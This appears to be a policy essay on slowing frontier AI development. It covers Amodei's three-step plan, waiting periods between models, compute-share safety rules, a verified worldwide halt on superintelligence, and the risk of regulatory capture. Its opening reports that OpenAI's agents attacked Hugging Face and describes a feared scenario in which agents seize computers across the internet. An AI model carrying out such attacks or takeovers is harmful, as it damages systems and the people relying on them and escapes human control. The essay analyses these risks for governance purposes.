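In September Amodei argued that the time had come for a pause. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, whereas today's models can. He says he changed his view because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

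His plan has three steps, and by early December 2026 only the first was well under way.

| Step | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee | Anthropic gave this access to a team from METR in October, and OpenAI has promised to do the same |
| Companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace | Anthropic and OpenAI have published proposals, but no limit binds them or their rivals |
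| Democratic governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states | Washington has taken steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing, but the two have no agreement on pace |

Evaluators matter to the later steps because a company won't slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

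In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the access is still less than an employee gets, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also expects careless companies to satisfy a reporting law with documents that reveal little. Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps its scaling policy separate.

Amodei's November essay adds two limits on speed. One is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The other would let the agency block the training or use of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, though he doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

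The waiting period would have its greatest effect if AI systems could build their own successors. Suppose each model does all the research for the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company could get through about four generations a year, however quickly the models worked, and with a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts it with the longer wait Amodei wants in law. Developers today take months over each major model, so even 90 days might not slow them much, particularly if older models continued the research in the meantime. A company could also avoid the wait by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much more capable" model.

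Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, objected that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He seems right about the waiting period, but his objection seems too strong for the thresholds, because the agency could set them low enough to stop development altogether.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, where Westover works, suggests a rule that doesn't require anybody to judge a model's safety. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, and the government would adjust the minimum as models became more capable. Auditors would check the shares. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by passing off ordinary research as safety work. If the minimum rose from 20% to 80%, the computing power left for other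 purposes would fall by three quarters, which would affect customers as well as research.

None of these limits is in force. Anthropic has acted on some of Amodei's principles. It has delayed its next model, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with plans to add more than a hundred others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. But Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Other developers have not all slowed down either. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

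Amodei's plan is also a form of balancing, since he wants a "balanced rate" of progress and would slow down only as much as the American lead over China allows. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* includes a similar limit for individual companies. A developer would promise not to advance faster than it safely could, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a clearly less cautious competitor.

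Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it, and doesn't specify which abilities matter, how large a lead would be dangerous, or for how long. Without some answer to these questions, nobody can say how much safety the United States should give up to stay ahead.

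### Halting superintelligence everywhere

MIRI and others want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide until it can be done safely. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban until there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety reported on it. People could still use existing AI systems during such a halt.

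A halt that everybody obeyed would remove competition between countries as well as companies, because nobody would be allowed to win. Nobody would have to rely on rough estimates of how dangerous each new model is, either. But people would lose whatever superintelligence could have done for them during the halt.

The plan in *Keep the Future Human* first requires at least the United States and China to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They would then agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI, and bring in other countries.

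Inspectors could probably find a large training run today. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^27 calculations would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for about nine and a half months. They would use as much electricity as a small city, which is hard to hide from satellites or the power supplier.

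Research would make this harder. If better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds every year, after five years about 400 of the same chips could do the job in the same time and would fit in one large room. A lasting halt therefore has to restrict research as well as chips. MIRI's researchers accepted this in a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

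Restrictions on research are especially hard to enforce, because a few people can do a lot of it with ordinary computers. They would also interfere with scientific freedom far more than any of the laws American states have passed.

For declared data centres, inspectors might use what *Keep the Future Human* calls attested training, in which the computers produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing used to train a particular model. This could catch an owner who lied about a training run, but not one who hid the chips. To find hidden chips, inspectors would have to trace chips from the few factories that make them. If the world had ten million advanced chips and the records were wrong by 1%, a country could hide 100,000 of them, enough for the large run described above.

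IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before either country agrees to a limit. This preparation would be useful even to people who oppose a halt now, because a government can't quickly negotiate an agreement it has no way to check.

Earlier treaties give some idea of how much verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two superpowers inspected each other's sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. AI resembles missiles in that the largest projects need big, visible facilities, but its equipment, like that of biology, has many harmless uses, which makes cheating easier to deny.

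An agreement that one side broke in secret could be worse than none, since the cheater would take the lead while the other side stopped. Negotiations could also encourage a rush to train stronger models before the ban began. Someone would also have to enforce the ban. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. If the country that owned the data centre had nuclear weapons, such a strike could lead to a catastrophe.

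Supporters of a halt reply that a government has no reason to cheat once it understands that superintelligence would kill its own people too. But this argument holds only if governments believe in the danger, and in September President Trump called it a hoax. Leaders who put the risk at 5%, as the median AI researcher did, might still be tempted by the advantage of building superintelligence first.

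### Who would control the controllers

A regulator that can stop any model could misuse that power by favouring a friendly company or keeping the strongest AI for the government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI with human intentions and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. The worry has some basis, since the Trump administration was approving OpenAI's customers in June.

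Lawmakers can limit this power in ordinary ways, such as requiring a regulator to publish its reasons, letting companies appeal to a court and dividing the assessments among several bodies. These protections take time, and a regulator using an emergency power to stop a model can't wait for all of them.

Delaying public release can concentrate power too, because the developer and perhaps the government keep a powerful model that nobody else can use. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Access to finished models needn't conflict with a speed limit. But if these measures let more companies train frontier models, the race could get worse, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

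An unregulated race could also concentrate power, since a company or country that gets far ahead may end up with more power than any regulator has today. A halt would prevent that for as long as it lasted, though inspectors would need extensive powers over chips, data centres and researchers to enforce it.

### Rules that help the companies asking for them

Amodei wants to slow the AI industry, which his company was leading when he first proposed a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts his point that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. In November, when Amodei announced the delay and his proposals for a law, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but investors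 evidently didn't see the plan as a disaster for the company.

Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because much of the expense of complying is fixed. Spending $250 million on compliance would add 1% to a $25 billion training budget but 25% to a $1 billion one. Amodei would therefore apply his rules only to frontier companies. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that exempting smaller companies spares them the burden. The exemption also can't be complete if a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply.

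The companies' influence could be greatest over a body they run themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea. Such a body could hire people who understand the technology and pay them well. But the companies it supervised would supply much of its money and expertise, whereas the public agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want would at least answer to Congress.

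A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, since a limit that binds every developer in a race can benefit the public as well as the developers. A better test is how a proposal would affect the company behind it. Amodei takes two positions that a company seeking only protection probably wouldn't. He opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by complying with safety regulations, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

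Anthropic's lobbying has been less impressive. Bullock pointed out that the only federal bill it had supported was its own October draft, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophe. He suggested writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly. Its response would be a fair test of whether it backs such a law, and better evidence than another essay.

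### Where restricted work might go

Winter and Bullock warn that strict rules may drive AI development to countries with less oversight. Moving a frontier developer abroad would be slow, because the developer would need enormous data centres and chips, whose supply the United States and its allies largely control. The greater danger is that researchers will leave, or that developers already working in other countries will take the customers.

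Companies can also avoid a rule without moving their work abroad. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, a law on public release would still let companies build ever stronger models for their own use. A law that covers training and internal use would close that gap but would need inspectors inside the companies. Military projects are even harder to regulate, since governments tend to exempt their own work from their rules.

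### Somebody still has to decide

Winter and Bullock's plan leaves the decision about acceptable risk for later. A licensing system gives that decision to assessors and to whoever writes their instructions. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and the three assessors in the earlier example now have to approve unanimously instead of by majority. The stricter rule holds back about 400 more safe models for each extra dangerous one it stops, so it is worth having only if releasing a dangerous model is at least about 400 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That is easy to accept if the danger is extinction, but it may not be if the model helps with fraud. The assessors have to make this comparison even if they call their decision a safety condition.

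Under a speed limit, an agency would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which safety improvements are enough to match them. Amodei's plan would also make competitiveness part of the decision again, this time at the national level.

An international halt comes closest to removing the need for balancing. As long as everyone obeyed it, no company or country could fall behind another by being careful. But governments would still have to weigh the lost benefits when agreeing to the halt and when considering whether to lift it. If nine in ten scientists eventually thought superintelligence was safe, someone would have to decide whether that counted as broad agreement, and sick people whom it might help would have to wait for that decision.

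Moving the decision to a regulator still changes the incentives, because an official doesn't lose customers when a rival releases a model first. Regulators could be too lax, for example because the president wants to beat China, or too strict, because officials usually fear blame for a disaster more than blame for a delayed cure. But courts and legislators can make regulators publish their reasoning and can change their instructions. They have much less control over a company that weighs the risks in private.
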